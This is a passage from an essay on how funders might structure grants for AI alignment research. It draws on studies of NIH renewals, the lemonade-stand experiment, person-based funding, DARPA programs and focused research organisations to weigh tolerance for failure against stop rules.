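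Alignment teams waiting in Coefficient Giving's queue could face the same kind of gap, and a late renewal may not bring back the people who have left. Alignment researchers may find new work more easily than biologists do, but their team would still lose them.

### Whose job depends on the grant?

A longer grant makes researchers' jobs more secure only if their employer uses it to offer longer contracts. Suppose a university wins a five-year alignment grant and hires four researchers on one-year contracts. The professor in charge can plan for five years, but each researcher still has to secure a renewal or another job within 12 months. The researchers have good reason to prefer projects that will produce a paper by then, whatever the funder intended.

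An employer can also offer fairly secure jobs without long grants. A laboratory with two R01s that end in different years can move people from one to the other while it waits for a renewal, so no single decision puts everyone's salary at risk. An alignment organisation with several grants could do the same, provided its funders don't all run short of money at once and their terms allow it to move staff between projects.

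The person who chooses a risky project may not be the one who loses most if it fails. Faculty in the interrupted laboratories mostly kept their jobs because their universities had made longer commitments to them, but their postdoctoral researchers and technicians had no such protection. A laboratory head who makes the next grant renewal depend on an unusual idea therefore also puts other people's jobs at risk, and some of those people may leave before the idea has been properly tested.

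The founders of a small alignment nonprofit are more exposed than a tenured professor, because no university will pay them if the grant ends. But a founder with a public reputation will probably find another position sooner than a junior researcher whose only project is unfinished, or an operations manager whose work never appears in a paper. Researchers who need a visa have a further reason to avoid risk. In the NIH study, among staff who left US employment because of a funding gap, nearly all of those born abroad left the country, compared with about 30% of those born in the United States.

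## When should failure be tolerated, and when should a project be stopped?

Continuing to fund a failing project protects the people working on it but uses money that could have gone to a better idea. People tend to avoid unfamiliar ideas if an early failure could end their funding. But a funder that can't stop a failing project has good reason not to start the most uncertain ones. A funder can often ease both problems by ending a project without dismissing the people who worked on it.

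### The lemonade-stand experiment

Ederer and Manso tested the first claim in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, the price, and the drink's colour, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a fairly profitable recipe for the business district and mentioned never having tried to sell anywhere else. The best location was the school, but participants who moved there also had to change the recipe and the price to do well, so moving usually lowered profits at first.

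Ederer and Manso randomly assigned 293 people to five payment schemes, in a currency of "francs" worth one cent each.

| Payment scheme | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Participants at the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a period, whatever the profit | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of the profits from periods 11–20 only | 82% | 80% |
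| The same, but the game ends after period 10 if profits so far are below 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 59% | 65% |

People who received half of their profits in every period mostly adjusted the old recipe and made an average profit of 96 francs a period. Those who received a share of profits only in the second half of the periods explored much more and made the highest average profit, 111 francs. People on a fixed wage averaged 102 francs.

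Removing the penalty for early failure wasn't enough on its own. People on a fixed wage also lost nothing by exploring, but they spent less time on their decisions than people who expected a share of later profits, and fewer of them kept careful records (55% versus 82%).

The threat of an early end eliminated the extra exploration. Participants could earn 800 francs in ten periods without leaving the business district, so the stop rule gave them a reason to stay there. Offering 250 francs to anyone whose game ended early restored about a third of the lost exploration. The payment may also have helped people find the best location, but this is less certain. The table's 45% and 65% exclude people whose games ended early. When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location at the end of period 10, the threat was still clearly harmful, but the payment's benefit was small enough to be due to chance.

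The threat had a greater effect on participants who disliked risk. They explored less and earned less than others under the same terms. With the payment, the difference in exploration between the two groups was small and could have been due to chance.

An hour-long game can't show how researchers would behave over several years. Participants earned only about $24 on average, had no job to lose, and saw their profits after every period, while alignment researchers may wait months for an ambiguous result. Huang (2025) registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The registry still listed the study as ongoing in March 2026. Only the Shanghai group will face the threat of an early end.

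### Investors who keep paying

Venture capital offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (Tian and Wang, 2014) measured how willing investors were to keep funding companies that were doing badly. Companies with more tolerant investors were more innovative, and tolerance mattered most for companies at high risk of failure. The paper also reports that the result doesn't simply reflect which companies tolerant investors pair with.

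But their sample contains only companies that eventually went public. An investor who rescued one good company and wasted money on nine hopeless ones would look excellent in this sample, because the nine failures wouldn't be in it. The study is therefore better evidence that patience helps companies that survive than that patience is worthwhile overall.

An investor's tolerance for failure also depends on its circumstances. Tian and Wang found that venture capital firms became less tolerant when they were short of capital or worried about their careers, and that less experienced firms were more exposed to both pressures. A new alignment fund might want to support risky work and still find it hard to explain three failed grants to its donors.

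### Which NIH grants get renewed?

Scientists who took more risks with an NIH grant were less likely to have it renewed. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) covers 103,164 funding periods of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed about 45% of them, and the rate had fallen to 36% by 2015.

Azoulay and Greenblatt could not see how much risk each scientist had meant to take, so they estimated it in four ways from the papers that credited the grant. The last column below shows the difference in renewal rates between the riskiest and safest tenths of grants, as of the February 2025 version. They adjusted for the scientist's age, citations and past funding, the university's NIH funding, and other differences.

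| Measure | What counts as risky | Fall in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | Later researchers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it drew on | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | Papers combine keywords that the scientist had not combined in the previous five years | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | Papers combine keywords that appear together in no other funded proposal from the same NIH institute, review committee and year | 4.0 points |

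On the disruption measure, the riskiest grants were about a quarter less likely to win renewal than the safest. But most of that gap came from unusually safe grants doing well. The safest tenth did 8.9 points better than grants in the middle, while the riskiest tenth did only 2.2 points worse. The most disruptive grants did better than slightly less disruptive ones.

Novelty had the opposite effect. Grants did better at renewal if their papers used keyword combinations that had first appeared in the medical literature within the previous three years. Azoulay and Greenblatt warn against treating novelty as a measure of risk, because a scientist can work on a fashionable new subject without taking much risk. Their warning is a reason for caution about the European Research Council study, which treated novelty this way, although it measured novelty differently.

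Scientists seem to have faced a penalty for changing direction even when they had told NIH they would. The penalty was about as large when the original proposal had already departed from the scientist's earlier work as when it had not. Reviewers had approved those proposals, so approval of a risky plan evidently gave little protection at the next review.

#### Is the penalty too large?

NIH may be right to apply some penalty, since reviewers can't easily tell a bold failure from bad work, and a public agency has to justify its spending to politicians. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty is too large, partly because it was larger for new investigators on most of the study's measures. Reviewers know least about new investigators, so they would learn the most by letting these scientists continue.

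Among the grants that NIH renewed, research from the riskier ones went on to attract more citations in patents. This also suggests that a risky project had to be better than a safe one to win renewal, since we would not necessarily expect the difference if reviewers had treated the two equally. The evidence is mixed, though. On the extreme-outcomes measure, the pattern reversed after an adjustment for how productive the grant had been.

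Azoulay and Greenblatt's measures can't always distinguish a scientist who took a risk from one who had uneven luck. They define risk-taking in their revised abstract as a choice scientists make in advance, but a grant with one famous paper and one ignored paper counts as risky even if the scientist expected both to do moderately well. The data also exclude projects that produced no papers. Risky projects that produced nothing probably had little chance of renewal, so the true penalty for risk-taking could be larger.

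The data also don't distinguish scientists who failed to win renewal from those who never applied. Most scientists probably did apply, since the share of grants renewed in 2015 was close to NIH's published success rate for renewal applications. These results are associations, so some unmeasured difference between the scientists could explain part of the gap.

### Projects worth starting only if the funder can stop

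NIH or an alignment funder could respond by promising never to stop a project early. In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) expect investors who make such promises to pick less radical projects. The "guillotine" is an investor's readiness to cut off funding quickly. A small example shows why they expect this.

A funder is considering two hypothetical alignment projects. Each costs $1 million in its first year, which is enough to learn whether the idea works, and another $4 million to complete. The first uses familiar methods and has an 80% chance of working, and the funder values a success at $7 million. The second has a 10% chance of working, but a success would be worth $40 million to the funder.

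If the funder can stop after the first year, the uncertain project has an expected gain, in millions of dollars, of

0.1 × (40 − 4) − 1 = 2.6

If the funder has promised to complete it, the expected gain is

0.1 × 40 − 5 = −1

| Expected gain | Familiar project | Uncertain project |
|---|---|---|
| Funder can stop after one year | $1.4 million | $2.6 million |
| Funder must complete the project | $0.6 million | −$1.0 million |

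A funder that can stop funding a project would prefer the uncertain one, while a funder that has promised to continue would fund only the familiar one. The promise therefore doesn't help the researchers with the uncertain idea, even though it makes the funder sound more willing to take risks.

In *Innovation Policies*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe this cost as shares that a company's founders give up. If the two projects were companies, an investor in the familiar one would need to own 75% of it to break even, or 89% after promising to continue. For the uncertain company, the promise would raise the required share from 35% to 125%, which is impossible, so only an investor who kept the right to stop could fund it.

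Being able to stop a project is more valuable when tests are cheaper. In the example, a funder that can stop after the first test should try an idea worth $40 million if its chance of success is at least 2.8%, while a funder that must continue needs at least 12.5%. If AI agents reduced the cost of the first test to $200,000, these thresholds would fall to about 0.6% and 10.5%. The first funder could then try far more ideas. The second would still reject most of them because it would have to complete every project it started, and the cost after the first test would be the same as before.

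#### How much the first year reveals

The right to stop a project is useful only if the funder learns something before most of the money is spent. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf emphasise in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that investors can learn a new technology's potential only through a series of investments. They may learn too little from the first investment. If reviewers in the example wrongly stopped half of the good projects, the uncertain project's expected gain would fall from $2.6 million to $0.8 million. If they also let one in five bad projects continue, hardly any gain would remain.

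Azoulay and Greenblatt describe two medical ideas that took very different lengths of time to yield results. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren challenged decades of medical opinion by proposing that a bacterium caused stomach ulcers. They could test this fairly directly, by identifying the bacterium in patients and by having Marshall swallow some to show that it inflamed the stomach. Judah Folkman's early work on how cancers grow new blood vessels met extreme scepticism and was hard for others to build on. For more than a decade, few scientists were willing to take it up.

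A strict review after one year might well have let Marshall continue and stopped Folkman. Both had unpopular ideas, but only Marshall had a quick way to convince a reviewer. Some alignment ideas, especially those about AI systems that don't exist yet, also lack a quick way to do this. A reviewer who sees no result from such an idea after a year has learned very little, and shouldn't treat the lack of one as a reason to stop.

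### Starting many projects and dropping most of them

A funder with good early evidence can start many uncertain projects and complete only the few that work. In the example, ten first-year tests cost $10 million and identify one good idea on average, which costs another $4 million to complete, so each success costs about $14 million. A funder that completed every project would spend $50 million per success, more than the success is worth.

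This calculation treats the ten ideas as fixed, but researchers who expect the funder to drop most projects may propose different ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a pandemic-era program that made quick research grants. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would change their research substantially if funders' demands didn't constrain them. The lemonade-stand experiment is cleaner evidence of the same response because Ederer and Manso varied only how they paid each group.

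Suppose ten alignment teams each choose which of the two projects to propose, and the funder can stop any project after a year. If all ten propose the uncertain one, the expected total gain is $26 million. If five propose the familiar one for fear of losing their jobs, the total falls to $20 million. The funder could remove that fear by promising to complete every project, but it could then afford to accept only familiar ones, for a total of $6 million. In this example, the funder does much better by keeping the right to stop projects, even though this makes some teams cautious.

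### Keeping the people after the project ends

The funder can also stop failed projects but keep paying the researchers for a while. If a year of pay costs $1 million per team, and nine out of ten uncertain projects fail, promising a year of pay after failure costs $0.9 million per project on average. The uncertain project's expected gain falls from $2.6 million to $1.7 million, so it is still well worth starting.

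But paying people to do nothing is expensive. If the promise persuaded all ten teams to propose the uncertain project, the funder's total gain would be $17 million, less than the $20 million it could expect with five cautious teams and no promise. A year of idle pay would be worthwhile only if at most two of the ten teams would have proposed the uncertain project without it. If the researchers could move straight to other work worth their salaries, protecting them would cost almost nothing, and the total would return to $26 million.

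An organisation with several projects can move people off a failed one, so failure costs it less than it costs a funder whose grantee has only one project. A small nonprofit with one idea would need phase-down funding. That funding still makes it easier for staff to admit that the idea has failed, and they may also use the time to write up what went wrong.

#### What the evidence supports

Ederer and Manso's payment to participants whose lemonade stands closed is the closest thing to a test of stopping a project while protecting the person. It encouraged exploration, but much less than removing the threat of closure did. The payment was small, probably less than half of what a participant could have earned by continuing. Participants whose games ended also left the experiment, so it tested severance pay rather than a move to another project. Researchers who knew they would keep their jobs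 might respond more strongly.

HHMI's results give this view more support, because its lenient first review protected people whose first ideas had failed. But HHMI let investigators decide when to drop an idea, so we can't infer from their success how researchers would respond if a funder or director decided for them.

Tian and Wang's results can't separate the two kinds of tolerance, because an investor who keeps funding a struggling company usually protects both its idea and its founders' jobs. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's argument is similarly limited when applied to research, because an investor who stops funding a startup with one product will probably close the company, whereas a research director can close a project and keep the team.

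The penalty for risk in NIH renewals shows that risky lines of research lost money, but not how often the scientists lost their laboratories or jobs. Reviewers score the investigator and the university as well as the proposed research, so a refusal could reflect doubts about any of them. About 60% of the papers scientists published during a grant didn't credit it, which suggests that many who lost a renewal had other work to continue with.

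Even researchers with secure jobs will avoid risky ideas if the rule for stopping projects favors safe ones. The rule in the lemonade-stand experiment did so because it required only profits, which the old recipe could provide. Requiring two papers within a year could have the same effect on an alignment team. Suppose the team is studying whether signals inside a model reveal that it is lying. The team could agree in advance to stop if, after six months, its method is no better at detecting deliberately planted lies than simply reading the model's answers. It couldn't pass that test by doing familiar work. But six months might be too short for a fair trial of a less developed idea.

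## Should money go to people, projects or whole teams?

A team can more easily drop a failed project and keep its researchers if the grant pays for the researchers rather than the project. Most funders consider both the person and the project, although people who want more grants for researchers often say that funders should "fund people, not projects". José Luis Ricón guesses on Nintil that NIH bases its decisions about 80% on the project and 20% on the person, while HHMI bases its decisions 30% on the project and 70% on the person.

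Some funders publish how much weight they give to the person and to the project. Reviewers for the Vici grant, a Dutch award of €1.25 million over five years, base 40% of the score on how innovative the proposal is and another 40% on the applicant's record. Canada's Foundation Grants were supposed to support outstanding people. The applicant's calibre made up 75% of the first-stage score, but reviewers assessed a research program at the second stage. The Dutch Spinoza prize comes closer to funding the person alone. Nobody can apply for it, and winners don't have to say in advance how they will use the money.

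A grant's terms therefore matter more to a researcher than whether it is labelled as funding for a person, a project or a team. The terms determine whether the researcher can spend the money on a new idea, what reviewers will judge at renewal, and who has a realistic chance of winning.

### Freedom to change the plan

Franssen, Scholten and colleagues (2018), in *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation*, compared five large project grants with three Spinoza prizes at successful Dutch research groups. The project grants were unusually flexible, so the main difference was that a panel had to approve a proposal first.

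Grant winners had removed much of the risk before they applied. One geoscientist said her group had already made its breakthrough, by accident, and that the grant paid for developing it. A mathematician whose first proposal had failed reapplied with much stronger evidence that her method would work. She didn't see why anyone would want risk in research, and thought applicants should try harder to find out beforehand whether an idea was sound.

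The prizewinners paid for things that would have been hard to put in a proposal. The leader of the geosciences group wanted to hire a molecular geneticist, but her managers refused to pay, and she had no record in genetics to show a panel. She used her prize to cover the salary for five years, after which the institute had agreed to take over. She also used it for small things, such as offering €1,200 so a visiting student could stay another month. A mathematician spent about half her prize on a colleague who was good at running an institute.

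Three prizes aren't enough evidence that this freedom leads to better science, and Franssen and colleagues don't recommend replacing grants with prizes, which go only to established scholars. Spinoza winners often hold large project grants as well. But the cases suggest that modest unrestricted funding can be very useful to a group whose other money is tied to projects.

### NIH's R35 awards

The Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, which offers scientists longer NIH grants in return for smaller budgets, also gives ordinary laboratories some of this freedom. It is one of NIH's R35 grants, and the agency's institute for general medical sciences (NIGMS) runs it. An R35 supports a laboratory's whole research program, usually for five years, so the scientist can drop one idea for another. In exchange, according to Good Science Project's *The NIH Should Expand Its “Person Not Project” Funding*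 (2023), the scientist must spend at least 51% of their research time on the grant's work and can't seek other NIGMS grants.

Most scientists haven't had to accept a smaller budget in exchange for flexibility, though the best-funded laboratories often have. NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) shows that scientists who converted existing grants into an R35 in 2021 typically received an annual budget 14% larger than their old one. Among those who already had at least $400,000 a year, the median change was an 11% cut.

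R35s are also easier to renew. In 2021 NIGMS renewed 86% of them, compared with 45% of R01s. Part of this gap arose because the first established scientists to get R35s had needed two R01s or one unusually large one to qualify. Among scientists renewing their first grant, the rates were 72% for R35s and 33% for R01s. One R35 holder at Duke University valued being judged on overall progress. That should make it safer to change direction, which NIH's reviewers seem to have penalised in R01 renewals.

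The evidence on results is limited. *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* (Robinson-Hamm, 2022) describes an NIGMS comparison in which established scientists with R35s published more papers a year than similar R01 holders. New investigators from the earliest R35 rounds also published more, but those from later rounds, who had had less time, did not. R35 holders also applied for fewer grants from other parts of NIH. Larger budgets may explain some of the extra papers. Good Science Project calls the gains slight and doubts that such a short comparison could detect rare discoveries.

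Good Science Project wants NIH to invite a random set of scientists to apply for R35s and compare them with scientists it didn't invite. Suppose 40% of the invited scientists got an R35, compared with 10% of the others. About 30% of the invited group would then have an R35 because of the invitation. If the invited group produced 3% more top papers, the effect on that 30% would be about 10%.

NIGMS may no longer be a good place for this trial, because more than 95% of its new awards to early-stage investigators are now R35s (Randolph, 2026, *Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation*), which leaves few new R01 holders to compare them with. In Britain, UKRI is funding a University of Sussex project on whether funders should support people or specific plans (*Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants*, 2025).

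### Does judging people favour the established?

The main objection to person-based funding is that it rewards people who have already had good jobs, good laboratories and time to build a reputation. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR) created Foundation Grants to give successful scientists the flexibility to follow new ideas, but ended them largely because of this objection. The 28 grants in the last competition averaged C$2.9 million over seven years, according to CIHR's *Foundation Grant* results.

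CIHR's *Key considerations for sunsetting the Foundation Grant program* compares applicants with winners in both the Foundation program and CIHR's ordinary project competitions.

| Share of the total | Foundation applicants | Foundation winners | Project applicants | Project winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 33.8% | 25.8% | 34.2% | 33.9% |
| Institutions outside the U15 group of large universities | 9.7% | 2.1% | 11.5% | 9.2% |
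| Biomedical research | 60.3% | 69.9% | 64.6% | 66.6% |

By these figures, Foundation applicants from outside the U15 were about a fifth as likely to win as those inside it. In the project competitions, applicants from outside were nearly four-fifths as likely to win. Foundation winners were also considerably older than Foundation applicants overall, while project winners and applicants were almost identical in age.

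The figures for women are from before CIHR intervened. When too few women had got through the first stage, CIHR began inviting more of them to the second, and women then won grants in proportion to their share of applicants. But by then only 28% of applicants were women, and CIHR didn't want to keep correcting the same problem in every competition.

In 2014, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR) split its funding into one program where reviewers mainly judged the applicant and another where they mainly judged the science. Holly Witteman and colleagues used the split as a natural experiment and studied almost 24,000 applications, The Hospitalist reported. *Gender gaps in research funding are due to less favorable assessment* (2019) reports that women's success rate was 0.9 percentage points below men's in the science-focused program and 4 points below in the applicant-focused one.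 Reviewers may have marked women down for equally good records. Some women may also have had shorter records because of earlier disadvantages, in which case even fair reviewers would have produced a gap.

#### Was Canada right to end the grants?

A review committee had recommended keeping the program with significant changes. *Message from the President* (Strong, 2019) explains that CIHR's leaders didn't think changes would be enough, and that the program had also failed to reduce the burden on reviewers. A group of scientists then wrote to ask for a new program of the same type. Strong replied that CIHR would not reverse its decision and invited them to contribute to its strategic plan.

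CIHR said that research quality had played no part in the decision, according to Dalhousie University's *Funding, News and Announcements* (2019). Ricón considers that a serious flaw. He writes on Nintil that he could find no analysis of whether the grants had led to better science, and that distributing money more fairly may come at the expense of research.

He is right that CIHR should have tried to find out. But the distribution of grants is some evidence of how well the program chose people. Scientists at smaller institutions did fairly well when reviewers looked mainly at their proposals, so it seems unlikely that almost none of them deserved a Foundation Grant. The comparison isn't exact, because different people entered the two competitions.

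Person-based funding doesn't have to exclude newcomers, because a funder can judge them by their promise if it compares them only with one another. NIGMS runs a separate R35 competition for early-stage investigators. Their success rate in 2021 was 42%, compared with 17% for those who applied for an R01. *From improvised to intentional* links the R35 program to scientists winning their first independent award one or two years younger.

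### Junior researchers in Japan

Project competitions can also favour people with status. Wang, Lee and Walsh, in *Funding model and creativity in science* (2018), studied Japanese professors, who could use both competitive grants and block funding from their universities. Block funding didn't depend on past results, but a chair (a full professor and a few junior colleagues) received only about $25,000 a year.

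Wang and colleagues asked professors how they had paid for the research behind a particular paper, and counted the research as competitively funded if at least a quarter of the money came from outside the university. They then scored about 1,300 papers for novelty by the pairs of journals the papers cited, much as the European Research Council study did. Competitively funded papers were slightly more novel on average, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

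The average combined opposite results for senior and junior researchers. Associate and full professors did more novel work with competitive money, while assistant professors did more novel work with block funding. Women also did more novel work with block funding, but they led only 5% of the papers, and the result was weaker under other definitions of competitive funding. Researchers outside Japan's seven most prestigious universities also did more novel work with block funding, but that difference could have been due to chance.

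Wang and colleagues tested whether panels had picked different projects or the grants had changed how people worked, reasoning that a grant can't have altered a project that went exactly as planned. The overall advantage of competitive funding was about the same whether or not projects had changed course, which suggests that panels chose more novel projects but the grants didn't make researchers more inventive. The disadvantage for assistant professors was larger among projects that had changed course, perhaps because junior researchers felt they had to deliver what they had promised or were less skilled at managing a grant. Wang and colleagues concede that this test involves "perhaps heroic assumptions".

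Nobody assigned the money at random, either. An assistant professor with both kinds of funding might have used the grant for a project that a panel would like and saved the block money for a more unusual one. In that case the grant wouldn't have made anyone more conservative, but the block money would still have paid for unusual work. Japan's junior academics also had more secure jobs than Americans on the tenure track, which may have made it easier to use the freedom that block money gave them.

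### Small grants without a panel

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) introduced Small Grants for Exploratory Research in 1989 in response to complaints about conservative reviewers, according to Seiken's *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*. The grants let program directors back speculative work that might not have survived ordinary peer review, without giving anyone years of freedom.

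According to the Federation of American Scientists, NSF made nearly 5,000 of these grants, averaging about $54,000, and more than 10% of the projects had links to transformative results. The figure comes from an evaluation for NSF, which Wagner and Alexander (2013) describe in *Evaluating Transformative Research Programmes*. The program cost around $270 million, or at most about $540,000 for each project linked to a transformative result.

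That looks like very good value, but "transformative" is a matter of judgment, and later grants may have paid for much of the work. Showing that program directors chose better than panels would also require scoring ordinary NSF grants in the same way. Still, the program is a counterexample to the idea that only long, person-based grants can support unusual research, because its grants were short, funded specific projects and worked as cheap first tests. A professor with a university salary can make good use of $54,000, but an independent researcher would have to live on it.

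### The team as the unit

Core support funds a whole team and lets it choose both its people and its projects. Azoulay and Li observe that promising directions are hard to predict and can shift, so funding people and equipment may have more lasting value than funding a specific project.

The best-known evidence on team size comes from *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), which analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. It found that small teams more often produced work that displaced what came before, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it wasn't simply due to different kinds of people working in each.

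They measured disruption as

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only its references. The score runs from −1 to 1. If 10 later papers cite only the new paper, 5 cite both and 15 cite only its references, the score is 5/30, or about 0.17.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli object in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025) that the score also depends on citation habits. In the same example, if later authors write longer reference lists, and five of the ten who cited only the new paper now cite one of its sources too, the score falls to −0.17, although the discovery hasn't changed.

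Studies of novelty have found different results. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which novelty rose with team size up to a point and then fell. In their own Japanese data, papers with more authors were more novel. A funder can't infer from any of this how large an organisation should be, because the studies measure the number of authors per paper, and an institute with 60 staff can write most of its papers in groups of three.

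Interest in funding independent teams is growing. In December 2025 NSF announced Tech Labs, an initiative to support full-time teams at independent research organisations. If these teams take as long to show better results as HHMI investigators did, it will be years before we know whether funding them works better than funding professors.

### Short records and shared engineers

Judging people mainly by their records would be a poor way to find many of the best alignment researchers, because some have short records or come from other subjects. A funder that scored records as CIHR did would probably favour well-known researchers from large AI companies and leading universities. Judging detailed proposals can also disadvantage newcomers with unusual ideas, who may have no early results to show. A separate competition for newcomers would help offset the advantage of established researchers,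 and small grants at an officer's discretion would help people who don't yet have results.

Much alignment work also needs engineers and computing that no single researcher can afford. Suppose six researchers each have a personal grant of $350,000 a year, of which $250,000 covers their own salary and overheads. They pool the remaining $600,000 to hire an engineer for $250,000 and buy $350,000 of computing. If two researchers leave with their grants, the other four can keep the engineer but have only $150,000 for computing, so losing a third of the researchers cuts the computing budget by more than half.

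A core grant to the team avoids this problem, since the money stays when people leave. It also lets a director hire for skills that nobody on the team yet has, as the Dutch geoscientist did with her prize. The case for core support is strong in experimental alignment work, where a shared tool may serve several projects, but weaker for theorists, who may need little beyond a salary and people to talk to.

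A core grant lets the director decide how to spend the money, but junior staff may get very little of that freedom. They may have to persuade a senior colleague before they can use the engineers or run a large experiment, and someone who falls out with the director can't take the funding elsewhere. Personal grants protect researchers from that. A funder could combine the two by paying for engineers and computing through the organisation while giving some junior researchers personal grants.

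## What happened in research programs with a fixed end date?

The director of a team on a core grant can choose people and projects freely, but will eventually have to apply to renew the grant. In a program with a fixed end date, staff can in principle spend the last year on research instead of on a renewal application. How well this works depends largely on who can end the program early and what jobs its staff can return to.

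| Program | Planned length | Who could end it early | What staff had afterwards | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS, a US military program on software that resists hacking | About four and a half years | The funding agency, DARPA | Their jobs at universities, institutes and companies | Ran to its planned end |
| Focused research organisations, nonprofits that each build one research tool | Three to seven years | Their boards and funders | Depended on where the technology went | The first were in transition by late 2025 |
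| Danish Centres of Excellence | Six years, then four more | The foundation, at one review | Permanent posts for tenured staff only | 44 of 50 won the full ten years |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Four years | OpenAI's executives | Places in other OpenAI teams | Dissolved after ten months |
| Safeguarded AI, a British program | About three and a half years | The funding agency, ARIA | Depended on their employers | Still running, with different goals |

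### DARPA's program managers

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958 as ARPA, employs about a hundred program managers, usually for three to five years. A manager designs a program, chooses the researchers and follows their work closely. The researchers stay on the payroll of their own university or company. José Luis Ricón notes on Nintil that ARPA projects can be as short as three years. DARPA sets specific milestones, and he thinks it might well cut a project after one year, which the Howard Hughes Medical Institute generally would not do.

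HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) began in 2012 and ran in three 18-month phases. Its researchers wrote software and proved mathematically that it would behave as specified, which rules out many kinds of attack. One of the main components was seL4, the small core of an operating system. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that such components held up under sustained attack by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher started the program but left before it finished, and two other managers ran it after her. Term limits for managers therefore don't have to interrupt the research, as long as someone at the agency still wants it.

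The home institutions gave HACMS researchers a place to work after the program ended, but not indefinitely. An Australian public research institute had created seL4 before HACMS began. The seL4 developers set up a foundation in 2020 to look after the code. A year later the national science agency, which had absorbed the institute, dropped the research group, and the group carried on at a university.

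HACMS also left a large problem unsolved. Ammann notes that the effort needed to prove software correct has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. About a decade later, her program is trying to reduce that effort with AI.

People who recommend the ARPA model usually mention ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. They less often mention Strategic Computing, a DARPA program that spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993 and fell far short of its goal. Histories of time-limited research contain too many famous successes, because few people write about a program that ended on time and led to nothing. A list of DARPA's inventions can therefore show that short programs sometimes work, but not how often.

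### Focused research organisations

Some research tools need more engineering than a university laboratory can provide, but would earn too little for a company to build and share widely. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to set up a separate focused research organisation (FRO) for each such tool. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical FRO as having 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million, and three to seven years to finish. According to its *About us* page, Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million for almost a dozen FROs.

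The best-known focused research organization (FRO) is probably Lean FRO, which develops Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Google DeepMind's AI used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Another FRO increased the number of samples researchers can process at once in protein analysis more than 27-fold. Cultivarium, which helps biologists grow and modify unfamiliar microbes, reports in a Business Wire press release that it has growth profiles and tools for over 300 of them. Dragonfly, which is building a telescope to map faint matter, has so far tested a prototype.

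These are the organisations' own accounts, and Marblestone and colleagues don't compare the reported results with what university laboratories might have done with the same money. They define true success as a change across a field, which may only become visible after an FRO has closed.

#### Milestones that didn't work

Convergent's early proposals copied DARPA by fixing numerical goals years in advance. Marblestone and colleagues found that they couldn't forecast the right goals that far ahead, even for engineering projects with a clear purpose. Teams learned most from failures. They now keep a fixed long-term aim, adjust the intermediate goals, and revise their near-term plans several times a year. They also set go/no-go points, when they test the project's premise and may abandon the project.

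Ricón argued on Nintil that a string of shorter grants with milestones could give most of the benefits of a long grant. Convergent's experience suggests this would work only if the funder let the milestones change. An alignment team would probably need at least as much flexibility, because its researchers often know less about what they will end up building.

A fast-moving FRO also finds it hard to raise more money halfway through, so Convergent tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start. Convergent is looking for funders who will pay for a small first stage to test whether a full-sized organisation is practical. The funders would be free to stop after that stage.

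#### The first ones to finish

Convergent asks each FRO to plan its ending from the beginning and to recruit a committee of experts to help. The technology might go to a permanent nonprofit, a government body or a company, depending on who could get the most people to use it. But the plans that Marblestone and colleagues describe are mainly for the technology, and the organization that takes it over won't necessarily have jobs for all the people who built it.

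The first transitions were under way by late 2025, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work. The two oldest FROs, Cultivarium and E11 Bio, which maps brain wiring, are only four or five years old. MIT dates both to 2021, while E11 Bio's *Focused Research Organization* page gives its launch as 2022. A third FRO, Forest Neurotech, was developing ultrasound devices for the brain. Two of its founders went on to co-found Merge Labs, a company OpenAI has invested in. This may be a good way to develop the technology, but it might disappoint a donor who had paid for a public tool.

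Recruitment went better than many people had expected. Convergent's critics had doubted that good scientists would give up academic freedom and job security for an untested kind of organisation. Marblestone and colleagues say they have hired former department chairs and heads of large projects, although they struggle to compete with technology companies for some highly paid posts. Alignment organisations compete with the same companies for staff.

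The format has reached Britain, where Convergent and the research agency ARIA have launched two FROs, according to Bolsamania's *Convergent Research and ARIA launch two new UK Focused Research Organizations*. Convergent is also considering FROs for controlling AI systems. An FRO would suit a team building a shared tool for examining the inside of AI models. It would suit the team in the first section's example less well, because that team was looking for a way to combine safety evidence and didn't yet know what it would look like.

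### Ten years in Denmark

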